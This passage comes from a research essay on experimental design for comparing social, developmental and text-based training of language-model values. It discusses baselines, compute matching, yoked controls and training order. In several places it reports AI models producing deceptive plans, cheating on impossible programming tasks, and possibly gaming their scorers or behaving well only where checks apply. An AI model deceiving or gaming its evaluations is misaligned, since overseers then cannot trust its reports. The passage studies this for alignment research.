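This procedure involves no development, because the models already reasoned at about stage 5 and all their target answers came from the last stage. Nobody responded to the models' conduct either. Despite its name, the method is a small example of training on value-dense text, so it belongs in the text condition of the experiment. A developmental condition would present material for each stage in turn and move on only when the learner had mastered it. A control condition would use the same material in shuffled order to isolate the effect of order.

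Endo's results are still a useful warning against judging either arm by what its models say. On 40 prompts that gave the model a persona with permission to deceive, GPT-4o's rate of deceptive plans fell from 62.5 to 12.5 per cent in Japanese and from 45 to 22.5 per cent in English. The Llama models still produced such plans in 75 and 87.5 per cent of cases after training. The larger Qwen model went from 22.5 to 37.5 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). Endo suggests that the GPT-4o models changed more because OpenAI's service probably adjusts all the parameters, whereas the others had lighter fine-tuning. The experiment can't separate that explanation from differences between the models. The paper should also be used with caution because notes in its bibliography describe two references as "plausible" entries.

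### The circularity problem

Suppose GPT-4 plays all the residents of the courier's town, and the courier is a much smaller model. After many rounds of complaints and thanks, the courier reports broken parcels honestly. Social experience may have made it honest, or it may have picked up GPT-4's habits from GPT-4's sentences, as it might have by reading GPT-4's essays. Training a weaker model on a stronger one's output is called distillation, and it works without any social contact.

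If the residents are honest, they learned it from text and ordinary fine-tuning, which shows that a system can acquire honesty without growing up in a society. A positive result with such partners therefore can't support the exclusion hypothesis, however large the effect. It can still support the claim that social training is more efficient or that its effects last longer. Groups of models do sometimes develop conventions that none of them started with, but these too would have arisen among systems trained on text.

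Stable Alignment is open to this objection. Its agents rated drafts using a prompt that specified harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful answers, so they did not have to discover any values. Liu, Yang and colleagues repeated the simulation using only agents trained without a reward model, such as text-davinci-002. The learner scored 7.31 instead of 7.35 on standard questions, so the gain did not depend on partners trained with RLHF. But the learner still had a stronger teacher, since text-davinci-002 has 175 billion parameters, 25 times as many as the learner.

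The experiment by Wang and colleagues gives an idea of how much a teacher can contribute. Their base model, Mistral 7B, scored 5.07 out of 10 for achieving its goals. Training on its own successful conversations raised the score to 5.83, while training on GPT-4's conversations raised it to 7.27. Doing both, with GPT-4's conversations first, raised it to 7.62, level with GPT-4. Copying the teacher improved the score almost three times as much as learning from its own interactions did. GPT-4 also contributed to the smaller gain, because it chose which of the model's own conversations to train on.

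One remedy is to use a simulator no stronger than the learner. *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (Pang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) has a single model play every part. The model answers a request and then acts out what would follow. For the question about the cash register, it might play the thief, the cashier and the register. It also plays a moderator, who rejects impossible actions and decides which characters find out about each event. After reading a summary of the consequences, the model criticises and revises its answer, and the researchers fine-tune it on the revisions. In 875 human ratings, a 13-billion-parameter model trained this way did better than GPT-4.

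No stronger teacher took part in the simulation, so distillation can't explain the revisions. But this also means the model can learn only from what it already knows. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this and say the method activates knowledge of social norms that pretraining left fragmented and underused. That would make the method a form of elicitation, and the text baseline should then receive elicitation too. The method also could not teach the rule about green parcels unless the experimenters wrote it into the residents' instructions.

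Scripted residents are another way to avoid the problem. They have learned nothing from text, and the experimenters know exactly which rule they enforce. They suit the invented norm well, since a program can easily detect a green parcel on a bridge. They also suit broken parcels if the program can compare the courier's report with the parcel. But they can't judge an excuse or notice a misleading half-truth, and a clever learner may discover what the script checks and behave well only in those cases.

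Human partners bring values that did not come from a language model, and judgement that scripts lack. The time they need depends on the task. A training run like Tennant and colleagues', with 1,000 episodes of five rounds, needs 5,000 moves from the opponent. At ten seconds a move, that is about 14 hours for one person, or 70 hours for five runs. Writing 169,000 samples at a minute each would take more than 2,800 hours. People are also inconsistent, and Tennant and colleagues point out that those who provide feedback for AI training are often unrepresentative.

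A sensible compromise is to use scripted residents for the green parcels and models of the learner's own size for most conversations about broken ones. A smaller group of human partners could then show whether the results hold when the complaints come from people.

### Checking that the treatment worked

If the social arm turns out no more honest than the text arm, social experience may add nothing, or the learner may never have learned from its partners. Experimental psychologists distinguish these cases with a manipulation check, a separate measurement of whether a treatment had its intended immediate effect. Here, the check would measure whether the partners' reactions changed the learner's behaviour during training.

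The study of the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this can fail unnoticed. Over five rounds against Tit-for-Tat, a player who always cooperates earns at least 12 points and one who always defects earns at most 8, because the program retaliates. Yet the model that Tennant and colleagues trained on points learned to defect nearly all the time. This is most likely because training credited each move only with the points from its own round, so a defection was never penalized for the retaliation it provoked in the next round. Before using such a setup, experimenters should confirm that the reward for each move reflects the partner's later reactions to it.

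Sorting the learner's moves by its partner's previous move, as Tennant and colleagues did, also helps show whether the learner is responding to its partner. A player who cooperates after cooperation and defects after defection is doing so. Their utilitarian model cooperated in both cases, so its good behaviour does not show that it was responding to its partner.

Changing the labels and layout can reveal whether the learner is responding to those features instead of what the choices mean. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2" after training, the models could not adjust. When they reversed both the rows and the columns of the table of points, the selfish model chose cooperation as often as it had chosen defection before, apparently because cooperation was now in the corner where defection had been. In the courier's town, the equivalent would be moving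 the bridge or reordering the options.

Conversations need their own checks. *Sotopia-RL* warns that trained social agents often lapse into short, formulaic replies that end the exchange early, which leaves the learner few reactions to learn from. Counting turns and words will reveal this. The learner may also adapt to the scoring system more than to its partners. On difficult tasks, GPT-4 rated Wang and colleagues' best model 5.71 for achieving its goals, while people rated it 4.29. The gap was much smaller for GPT-4 itself (5.89 from GPT-4 and 5.25 from people), which had not been trained on those ratings.

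Some runs will fail altogether. Tennant and colleagues excluded about one in six of their early runs because the model never produced a permitted move. Excluding failed runs is reasonable if the experimenters set the exclusion rule in advance and apply it to both arms. Otherwise they could drop them from only one arm.

The best check for the invented norm is to build a second town where residents object to brown parcels instead of green ones, and train copies of the same model as couriers in each town. Each courier should learn to avoid the colour its own town objects to. If couriers in both towns avoid green, or neither colour is avoided, they have not learned the rule from the residents' reactions. The experimenters might require each courier to break its own town's rule in fewer than 10 per cent of deliveries by the end of training, while still carrying the other colour freely. If the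 couriers don't meet this standard, the experimenters should fix the training before comparing it with training on text.

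## Matching the text-trained baseline for compute and data

Once the couriers have learned their own towns' rules, the experimenters can compare social training with training on text, but the result will depend heavily on how they build the text arm. If the social arm got more computation, data or attention from the researchers, any of these could explain why its couriers report broken parcels more honestly.

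### What experimenters can hold equal

The comparison tests something different depending on whether the experimenters match the arms on the learner's own computation, the computation of the whole pipeline (including the models that play the residents), training tokens, distinct examples or human labour.

| Held equal | Question the comparison answers | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's computation | Does the learner gain more from social training than from the same amount of training on text? | Cost of producing the material |
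| Whole-pipeline computation | Which method makes better use of a fixed computing budget? | Number of training tokens |
| Training tokens | Does a token of conversation teach more than a token of text? | Variety of the material and cost of producing it |
| Distinct examples | Does the social arm do better only because it meets more situations? | Length of each example |
| Human labour | Should people spend their hours responding to the learner or writing for it? | Computation and amount of material |

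No two arms can match on everything. Conversations are usually shorter than documents, so two arms with the same number of tokens will have different numbers of examples. A simulated town also needs compute to run the model that plays its residents, while existing books need none to write, so two learners with equal training can differ greatly in total compute. Before training starts, the experimenters should choose which quantity to match based on their hypothesis, and add a second text arm if they want to test two versions of that hypothesis.

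Even "the same number of tokens" is ambiguous, because it can count all the tokens a learner reads or only those it is trained to predict. A courier may read 200 words from the residents for every 20 it writes, and may be trained to predict only those 20. The text-trained baseline usually learns to predict every token it reads. Experimenters should report both counts for each learner.

Matching the two arms on human labour can leave the text arm with very little data. One person would need 14 hours to play the opponent in a training run like Tennant and colleagues'. In that time, a person writing 1,000 words an hour would produce only 14,000 words of stories about fair play.

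Both arms should get the same number of tuning trials, whatever else the experimenters match. Suppose they try 20 versions of the town but train the text arm once, with default settings. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 20 equally good versions will beat the average by about 9 points through luck alone. After tuning, the experimenters can pick the best settings for each arm and train fresh models with them for the final comparison.

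### Counting the computation

When a language model processes a token, it performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter and costs about twice as much again. For a model with N parameters and D tokens, this gives two common approximations:

training ≈ 6 × N × D operations

generation ≈ 2 × N × D operations

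Suppose a 1-billion-parameter learner trains on 2 billion tokens of social interaction written by a 70-billion-parameter simulator. Training the learner takes 6 × (10⁹) × (2 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Generating the tokens takes 2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10⁹) = 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations, about 23 times as much. A text-trained baseline of the same size gets 2 billion tokens if it matches only the learner's training compute, but about 49 billion if it matches the whole pipeline's 2.92 × 10²⁰ operations.

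The larger figure assumes that the text already exists. If the 70-billion-parameter model has to write the documents as well, each token takes as much compute as a token of the residents' talk, and generating 2 billion tokens uses up the pipeline budget too. So when one model both plays the residents and writes the documents, the arms can match on both compute and data. Every training run can still reuse the documents, which take 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations to generate once. An online simulation has to generate new conversations for each run, which takes 1.4 × 10²¹ operations over five runs.

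In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) decided against these approximations, which leave out attention and the embedding parameters. Attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, adds significant compute in small models with long contexts. Leaving out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, causes systematic errors. Attention could matter in long conversations with a 1-billion-parameter courier.

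The simulator also uses compute to process what the residents hear. If ten residents hear every remark and each has private instructions, the simulator may have to process the remark ten times. That could raise its compute to 2.8 × 10²¹ operations, which would raise the text arm's share under a pipeline match to about 470 billion tokens. If the learner generates half of the 2 billion tokens, this adds 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, a sixth of its training compute. The experimenters should also count the compute for any conversations they generate and discard, and for any model that scores the results.

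The largest omission is the simulator's own pretraining. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, pretraining a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, roughly 2,000 times as many as it uses for the conversations. A laboratory that already has the simulator can leave these operations out, but an estimate of what it takes to produce values from scratch has to include them.

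Busbridge and colleagues found that counting the computation used to train a teacher model can change which training method looks better. They compared ordinary training on text with distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. Their students ranged from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation produced the better student when a teacher already existed and the student's compute budget was modest. Ordinary training always produced the better student when the budget also had to cover training the teacher. Given enough tokens or computation, it caught up even when the teacher's computation wasn't counted. The study measured how well students predicted text, so its results don't carry over directly to values. But a simulated town involves the same decision about whose computation to count, and experimenters should report the comparison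 both ways.

### Ordinary text, value-dense text and fine-tuning

The weakest reasonable baseline is to continue pretraining the text arm on ordinary web pages and books for as long as the social arm spends in the town. This controls for the extra training, but it can't teach the rule about green parcels. It is also a weak baseline for honesty, because another 2 billion tokens of the usual mixture will add little to the text the model has already trained on. If the social arm does better, the experimenters have learned only that training aimed at a value works better than training with no particular aim.

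A stronger baseline is value-dense text, meaning ordinary training documents chosen or written to express the target value. For the courier, these could include a story about a driver who reports a crushed parcel and loses the point, a customer's letter of complaint, or a memo about a false delivery report. The third baseline is text plus standard fine-tuning, which is closest to what developers do now.

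A fair test of the claim about social experience compares social training with training on value-dense text. Both arms then aim at the same value, and they differ in whether the learner reads about it or encounters it among others. Model raising, in practice, also consists of training on such text. The experimenters selected the values for both arms, since they filled the social arm's town with residents who care about broken parcels. A supporter of social training might object that this selection gives the text arm an artificial advantage, but the objection applies equally to the social arm.

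Comparing the social arm with the fine-tuned baseline tests a more practical question, whether social training improves on current methods. The comparison is less useful for the theoretical dispute because standard fine-tuning often includes reinforcement learning, which is already partly social, so a tie would not show that text alone was enough. The text-trained courier may still need a short stage of supervised fine-tuning to follow instructions and file a report. If so, both arms should receive the same stage, with no examples that favour honesty.

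Baines, Bostock and colleagues used this arrangement in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) to teach an invented set of rules. Midtraining is further training on documents after pretraining and before fine-tuning. In their task, an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. A fictional charter favours qualified crews that have had the fewest voyages that year, while a clerk who wants to save money picks the cheapest crew. They trained Gemma 3 12B, Google's 12-billion-parameter model, on documents about clerks who follow the charter. They then gave it general instruction training and 8,192 sample assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the samples taught the task without favouring either motive.

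In new cases where the two motives conflicted, the model followed the charter 65 per cent of the time after 50 million tokens of midtraining, compared with 22 per cent for a control model trained on ordinary text instead. When the documents described the charter but contained no worked examples of clerks applying it, the rate was only 37 per cent. A text arm made up of essays in praise of honesty would therefore be an unfairly weak baseline. The text arm should include many examples of specific couriers dealing with specific broken parcels.

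Introducing the documents late can also weaken the text arm. Minder and colleagues found that their first-person reflections did not improve models' choices on unfamiliar dilemmas when added only in the last stage of pretraining. The courier experiment introduces its value-dense text late too, because both arms start from a pretrained checkpoint. If the text arm loses, late exposure could be the reason.

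The experimenters could check this by adding a text arm whose pretraining data includes the documents from the start. At 20 tokens per parameter, pretraining a 1-billion-parameter learner from scratch takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, less than half of what the simulator uses for its conversations. This arm would not share a checkpoint with the social arm, so it should supplement the main comparison rather than replace it.

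### Unequal data in a study of animal compassion

A misleading result is most likely to come from differences in the amount of data. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) compared two ways of teaching Llama 3.1 8B Instruct compassion toward animals. One copy of the model trained on about 2,500 synthetic documents (such as policy memos, research abstracts and news articles) that presented concern for animals as part of competent work. Another trained on a similar number of question-and-answer pairs in which an assistant gave compassionate answers.

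They tested the models on ANIMA, a set of 26 questions about situations such as moving a colony of urban foxes or spraying a cornfield. A language model judged each answer on the relevant items from a list of 13 criteria. The model trained on documents scored 76.8 per cent and the one trained on question-and-answer pairs scored 40.4 per cent.

However, the documents contained 5.12 million training tokens and the pairs only 0.19 million, a 27-fold difference. This is partly because the model trained on pairs learned to predict only the answers, which averaged 74 tokens. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that they can't attribute the difference in results to the form of the data. Neither set involved social interaction, but the same imbalance could easily arise in a social experiment. If the larger set had been transcripts from a simulated town, the 36-point gap would have looked like strong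 evidence that social experience made the difference.

The two sets would have differed even with equal token counts. On a measure of similarity in meaning, pairs of documents averaged 0.48 and pairs of question-and-answer examples 0.21, so the documents were more repetitive. The repetition could have helped by reinforcing a few central ideas, or hurt by limiting the range of situations covered.

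Another of their comparisons matches the arms much better. They trained a control model on documents about urban density, a topic they chose for its similar political associations, and generated these documents in the same way. Each model trained on 2,700 documents and then on 5,000 unrelated question-and-answer pairs. The animal-welfare model scored 55.7 per cent on ANIMA and the control 44.8 per cent (p ≈ 0.001). This 11-point difference is a better estimate of the effect of the value content. The animal-welfare model also showed more compassion toward people, although its documents never mentioned them.

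The original 36-point gap did not last through further training. After 2,500 samples of unrelated instruction data, the model trained on documents scored 47.9 per cent and the model trained on question-and-answer pairs scored 41.7 per cent. After 5,000 samples, they scored 52.2 and 51.7 per cent, and the difference was no longer significant. Much of the documents' effect had gone by then, though the urban-density comparison suggests that some of it remained. The question-and-answer model gained 11 points from instruction data unrelated to animals, so ANIMA scores partly reflect how well a model answers questions in general.

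The model that wrote the documents also affected the results. Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave three models the same template and trained Llama on 1,000 documents from each. Llama scored 46.7 per cent with documents by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 38.4 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3 per cent with Grok-4-Fast's. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the spread is almost as large as the estimated effect of the value content. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also judged the ANIMA answers, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own writing. For the courier experiment, the same model should write the documents and play the residents, and a program should score the delivery reports.

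### Replacing part of the training data

One way to keep two arms equal is to replace some of the training data instead of adding to it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They trained two models by reinforcement learning, from the same starting point and with the same amount of compute. The baseline trained entirely on a standard mixture of tasks. For the other model, they replaced 5 per cent of the mixture with synthetic conversations and rewarded responses that showed beneficial traits. The 15 traits included truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, and the conversations covered 12 domains, including health, law and business.

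The model's responses only earned a score, so the training was not fully social. The study is useful here because the two arms' training differed only in that 5 per cent, so neither extra computation nor more total data can explain the results.

The model with the replaced data did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations that other teams or earlier projects had developed, covering deception, cheating on tasks, safety and health. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model was significantly worse on 3 evaluations.

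In a stricter version, the 5 per cent consisted only of conversations about health, and Jagadeesh and colleagues tested the model on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. The model did better than the baseline on 17, significantly so on 14, and significantly worse on 1. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks was 0.40, compared with 0.14 for the baseline. Training on the other domains, excluding health and science, also improved performance on health evaluations. Overlap between training and test topics therefore can't account for the gains.

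Another control used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. This model did not improve significantly over the baseline on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the original version did on seven. So the gains came from what the researchers rewarded, not from exposure to the conversations alone.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The trained model refused in 23.9 per cent of cases on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 per cent for the baseline, but it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases that both models answered. The published error bars reflect variation between test samples rather than between training runs. The trained model also gained 7.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, which is hard to attribute to better values. Some of the difference between the models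 may therefore be ordinary variation between two runs.

The equal computation covers only the models' training, and a count for the whole pipeline would add the computation used to write the conversations. The match also doesn't cover a separate test of harmful fine-tuning, in which the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning.

The courier experiment could use the same design with three arms that share 95 per cent of their training data. The remaining 5 per cent would be interaction with the residents in the social arm, value-dense documents in the text arm and ordinary text in the control. If each arm trained on 2 billion tokens, 100 million of them would differ between arms. The shared data would also help to keep the arms' general abilities equal, so that one courier doesn't fail only because it is worse at reading delivery notes.

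### Growth curves for the text arm

Even a perfectly matched comparison covers only one amount of data, and the ranking might change with more. The experimenters should therefore train the text arm at several sizes, such as 0.5, 2, 8 and 32 billion tokens, and plot its honesty score against the amount of text. Suppose the social arm reports broken parcels honestly 80 per cent of the time, and the text arm scores 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent at the four sizes. Each fourfold increase in text adds 10 points, so if the trend continued, the text arm would match the social arm at 128 billion tokens.

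Now suppose the scores are 40, 56, 64 and 68 per cent. Each gain is half the previous one. If that continues, further gains would total about 4 points and the curve would level off near 72 per cent, below the social arm. At 8 billion tokens, this text arm leads the other one, 64 to 60, so a comparison at that size alone would wrongly suggest that it is the more likely of the two to match the social arm eventually.

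Baines and colleagues measured how adherence to an invented norm grew with midtraining. The table gives the percentage of conflicting cases in which Gemma 3 12B followed the charter after different amounts of midtraining, with the same fine-tuning each time.

| Midtraining tokens | Documents about the charter | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 18 | 21 |
| 5 million | 39 | 29 |
| 19 million | 49 | 18 |
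| 50 million | 65 | 22 |

The documents appear to have no effect at 1 million tokens but a large one at 50 million, and the curve shows no sign of levelling off. The control models read nothing about the charter, yet their scores range from 18 to 29 per cent without any trend, which gives an idea of the noise. Each figure comes from one training run, so the 10-point difference at 5 million tokens could be due to chance, though the 43-point difference at 50 million almost certainly isn't.

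The size of the model also matters. Baines and colleagues repeated the procedure with a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which followed the charter in only 11 or 12 per cent of cases, however many of the documents it was trained on. Direct training on sample assignments that followed the charter raised its score to about 95 per cent, so it was able to do the task but didn't carry the rules over from the documents to its choices. GLM-4.5-Air, with about 110 billion parameters, reached 90 per cent after 190 million tokens.

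A laboratory that tested only the 4-billion-parameter model would have seen a flat curve and might have concluded that text can't convey the charter. A test with the 1-billion-parameter courier could lead to the same mistake. If its text curve is flat, the experimenters should repeat at least the largest text condition with a bigger model before they count the result as evidence for the exclusion hypothesis.

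A curve can also level off because the experimenters have run out of new documents. If they write 2 billion tokens and train on them 16 times to reach 32 billion, the later passes may add little, even though new documents would have helped. At least one large text condition should therefore contain no repeated documents. The test can also create a false plateau, because no courier can score 100 per cent if some broken parcels look intact in the delivery notes.

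Experimenters need several runs at each size, and enough sizes to estimate the ceiling, before they can claim that the text arm levels off below the social arm. Results at four sizes can suggest a bend, but random variation of a few points in the scores could produce or hide it. The experimenters should decide in advance what results would support the claim. For example, they could require that each of the last two fourfold increases add less than 2 points, and that the entire confidence interval for the estimated ceiling lie at least 10 points below the social arm's score.

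The social arm needs its own growth curve, even if it has only two or three points. Comparing the two curves shows how much text training it takes to match a given amount of social training. If the text arm needs 8 billion tokens to match what the social arm achieves with 2 billion, social training is four times as efficient per token and per unit of the learner's computation.

Which arm used more compute across the whole pipeline depends on where the text came from. If the 8 billion tokens already existed, the text arm used only the 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations needed to train on them, about a sixth of the social arm's 2.92 × 10²⁰. If the 70-billion-parameter model wrote them all, the text arm used about 1.17 × 10²¹ operations, four times as many as the social arm. If that model wrote 2 billion tokens and the learner read them four times, the text arm used 3.3 × 10²⁰, slightly more than the social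 arm.

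## Separating participation from content, order and feedback

Suppose the courier trained in the town reports broken parcels more often than the one trained on documents, although the experimenters matched their data and computation. The courier's life among the residents could explain the difference. But the town also differs from the documents in what people say, the order in which situations arise, how the residents react and usually the training objective (the quantity that training tries to raise or lower). Each of these other possible explanations needs its own control.

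| Difference between the town and the documents | Control that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Who acts | Train a second learner on the first learner's record |
| Training objective | Train an acting learner on its own record by next-token prediction |
| Order | Present the same episodes in shuffled order |
| Reactions | Remove or scramble the sanctions and keep the rest of the dialogue |
| What people say | Retell the conversations as third-person prose |

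### The yoked control

The control for participation comes from a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein. They raised kittens in the dark and let them see only in pairs, on a small carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other, known as a yoked control, around in a basket. Both saw nearly the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what they saw. The active kittens learned to stretch out a paw as a surface approached and to avoid an apparent drop. The passive kittens did not, although they caught up after two days of moving freely in the light.

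Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the design with pairs of networks that learned Atari video games. Each network estimated how good every possible move was and chose the best. The active network played the game, and both networks trained on the same stretches of its play, in the same order and with the same update rule. The passive network played only in tests. Across 57 games, the passive networks generally did not learn well from the data that was good enough for their active partners. By the middle of training, the two networks in a pair rated different moves as best in more than 75 per cent of situations on average.

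The likely reason is that a player who overrates a bad move will try it, score poorly and correct the estimate. If a passive learner overrates a move that the active player hardly ever makes, its data contains little to correct the error. In line with this, the gap narrowed when the active player made more random moves. It also narrowed when 10 to 20 per cent of the passive learner's data came from its own play, and disappeared at 50 per cent. In another version, the passive network began as an exact copy of a trained player and then learned from games played by the original, which had stopped learning. The copy's play still collapsed in all but the easiest games.

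These results somewhat support the idea that learners need to make their own mistakes, but they may not carry over to couriers. A network that always picks the move with the highest estimate is unusually sensitive to overrated moves, and a language model doesn't choose its words that way. *PA1-OPD* (2026), a study of pretraining with a teacher model, provides the nearest evidence for language. The student sometimes continued a passage with its own token, and the teacher then gave its probabilities for the next one. This improved on ordinary distillation for every dataset, even after the researchers discarded cases in which the student's token matched the original text. So feedback on a model's own output can add something to feedback on the corpus, at least for predicting text.

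For the courier, a yoked control would work as follows:

1. Train one courier in the town and save every situation, action, reaction and reward in order.
2. Take a second learner that has never been in the town.
3. Train it on the saved record, with the same batches and the same update rule, without letting it act.
4. Give both learners the same tests, then repeat the procedure with their roles reversed.

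The second step is difficult because earlier comparisons called for arms that start from the same checkpoint, and two learners with identical parameters that receive identical updates will remain identical. The update calculation doesn't include which learner acted, so the experiment could only find no difference. Ostrovski and his co-authors avoided this problem in their main experiment by giving the two networks different random starting weights. The couriers could come from two pretraining runs that differ only in their random seed, or they could first train on different samples of neutral text. Reversing the roles then cancels out any advantage of one starting point.

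For a language model, participation is a matter of how well the training data match the learner's own habits. Suppose the acting courier conceals 5 of every 100 broken parcels, the residents complain each time, and the yoked learner would have concealed 60. The yoked learner reads about 5 complaints, although its own conduct would have brought 60. If it would have concealed the same 5 parcels, it misses almost nothing. Experimenters should therefore track the probability the yoked learner assigns to the recorded actions. If it would nearly always have acted the same way, finding no difference between the two learners is only weak evidence that participation has no effect.

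### Keeping the objective the same

The obvious way to run this control changes the training objective as well as participation, because the courier in the town learns by reinforcement and the yoked learner trains on the transcripts by next-token prediction. Reinforcement makes an action less likely after the residents punish it, whereas next-token prediction makes every recorded action more likely, including the lies the courier told before it learned not to. The yoked learner also learns to predict the complaints that followed, but it may still imitate the lies.

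The remedy is an extra arm in which a courier acts in the town and then trains on its own transcripts by next-token prediction. Wang and colleagues similarly trained Mistral on its own conversations, but they kept only the highly rated ones. In the fourth and final arm, a yoked learner trains by reinforcement on another courier's record. The table gives invented rates of honest reporting, in per cent.

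| | Reinforcement learning | Next-token prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Acted in the town | 80 | 60 |
| Trained on another courier's record | 72 | 55 |

Of the 25-point gap (80 against 55), acting accounts for only 8 points under reinforcement learning or 5 under prediction, and the objective accounts for the other 17 or 20. Someone who compared only the conditions that scored 80 and 55 might attribute the whole gap to social experience.

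Reinforcement learning on someone else's record requires some care. A common update changes the parameters in proportion to

w × R × ∇ log p(a | s),

where p(a | s) is the probability that the learner gives to action a in situation s, ∇ log p(a | s) is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest, and R is the reward compared with the average. The weight w is the learner's probability for the action divided by that of the courier who took it. For a courier learning from its own latest actions, w is 1. If the yoked learner would have taken the action with probability 0.1 and the courier took it with probability 0.5, w is 0.2.

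Including the weight corrects for another courier having chosen the action, but the two learners no longer receive identical updates. Direct preference optimisation avoids the choice of whether to include it. The courier acts twice in each situation, the residents' reactions determine which action was better, and both learners train on the same pairs with the same loss.

### Interaction in the BabyLM challenges

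Small language models can be used to compare interactive training with training on text. BabyLM is an annual competition to train a language model on at most 100 million words, roughly as much language as a child might encounter. The 2025 competition added an interaction track, in which a student model could learn from a larger teacher's responses. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the organisers' baseline. A student with the GPT-2 Small architecture continued a passage from its first half, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct corrected the continuation. The student trained on the corrected passage by next-token prediction, then learned to prefer the correction to its own version.

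This student scored 54.1 on language tasks, compared with 55.4 for the same architecture trained on plain text. On measures of human-likeness, such as how well a model's predictions match people's reading times, the student scored 20.4 and the text-trained model scored 17.1. The winning entry in the track, which used reinforcement learning on a teacher's ratings of its stories, averaged 37.6 across both kinds of measure. The best text-trained baseline, which had a different architecture, averaged 43.5.

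The BabyLM organisers dropped the separate interaction track for 2026 because too few teams had taken part and no interactive entry had outperformed the entries in the main text track (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026). Teams may still use a teacher in the text tracks. The teacher's words count toward the same limit as any other text, and its rewards have a separate limit. This makes it easier to compare interaction with reading on equal terms.

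Other results from the 2025 competition were no more encouraging. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes models trained on dialogue and then with reinforcement learning. The best of them picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 56.4 per cent of the time, compared with 72.2 per cent for the baseline and 50 per cent for guessing. The models did better than the baseline at tracking objects in a story. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) improved a small model's dialogue with targeted training, but making the teacher adapt its responses brought only limited further gains.

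None of these comparisons isolates participation. In the organisers' baseline, the student acted, but it also received better text from Llama and trained on an additional objective. Comparison with a yoked student, trained on corrections to another student's writing, would show how much the results depend on a student receiving corrections to its own mistakes. The tests also measured language skills, and a method that does little for grammar might still affect honesty.

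### Staged and shuffled order

Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) tested whether a developmental order helps. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, they trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on the same 29 million words of transcribed conversation between children and adults in three orders. They sorted the conversations by the child's age, divided them into five blocks and trained on each block ten times before moving to the next. They also used conversations that GPT-4 had written for children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15. The table shows the percentage of sentence pairs in which the models preferred the grammatical sentence.

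| Order | Transcribed conversations | Synthetic conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest first | 75.6 | 78.2 |
| Oldest first | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| Shuffled | 76.9 | 79.5 |

Scores varied by one or two points between runs of the same kind in most conditions, so the differences are negligible. If anything, the natural order did worst on the real conversations. BabyLM results also suggest that order matters little. Charpentier and colleagues report that ordering the data from easy to hard was the most popular approach in 2025, but the most effective entries changed the architecture or the training objective. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the first challenge gave its award for compelling negative results to a study of such orderings.

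This evidence is about language rather than values. A learner could learn grammar equally well in any order and still need simple cases of honesty before it could understand a conflict between honesty and loyalty. The courier experiment should therefore test order directly. In the staged condition, the courier might first deliver parcels with obvious damage, then parcels whose damage only the customer would notice, and finally parcels that a friend has broken and asked it to keep quiet about.

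The shuffled condition should mix whole episodes but keep the lines within each conversation in order. When Feng and his co-authors scrambled the lines of transcribed conversations, the models did worse on both grammar and word meanings. The schedule should also be fixed in advance, because a model that moves on only after mastering a stage may get more training than its shuffled counterpart.

A courier trained in stages finishes with the hardest cases, which probably resemble the test most closely, so it might do well because of its last lessons rather than its first. Training a third group in reverse order can reveal this. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, is another confounder. Developers usually lower it as training goes on, so early lessons change the model more than late ones, whatever their content. Keeping the rate constant removes this difference.

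Giving an acting courier the same parcels in a new order changes its conversations, because how it acts depends on what it has already learned. Only yoked learners can receive identical material in different orders. Experimenters can give one courier's record to one yoked learner in its original order and to another in shuffled order.

### Critical periods and early moral lessons

Some supporters of developmental training expect order to matter especially for values. They propose introducing moral ideas in stages during pretraining, starting with simple ones such as harm, care and deception, then moving on to varied cases, conflicts between norms and finally a stable moral character. They argue that a model that already had the simple ideas would detect the moral aspects of everything it read later, and that early values would be harder to remove. They base part of their case on critical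 learning periods, early phases of training that limit what a network can learn afterwards.

The best-known study of these periods is *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) by Achille, Rovere and Soatto. They trained networks to classify pictures, first on blurred versions and then on sharp ones. If the blurred phase lasted too long, the networks never became as accurate as networks trained on sharp pictures from the start. But when the early pictures were upside down or had systematically swapped labels, the networks largely recovered.

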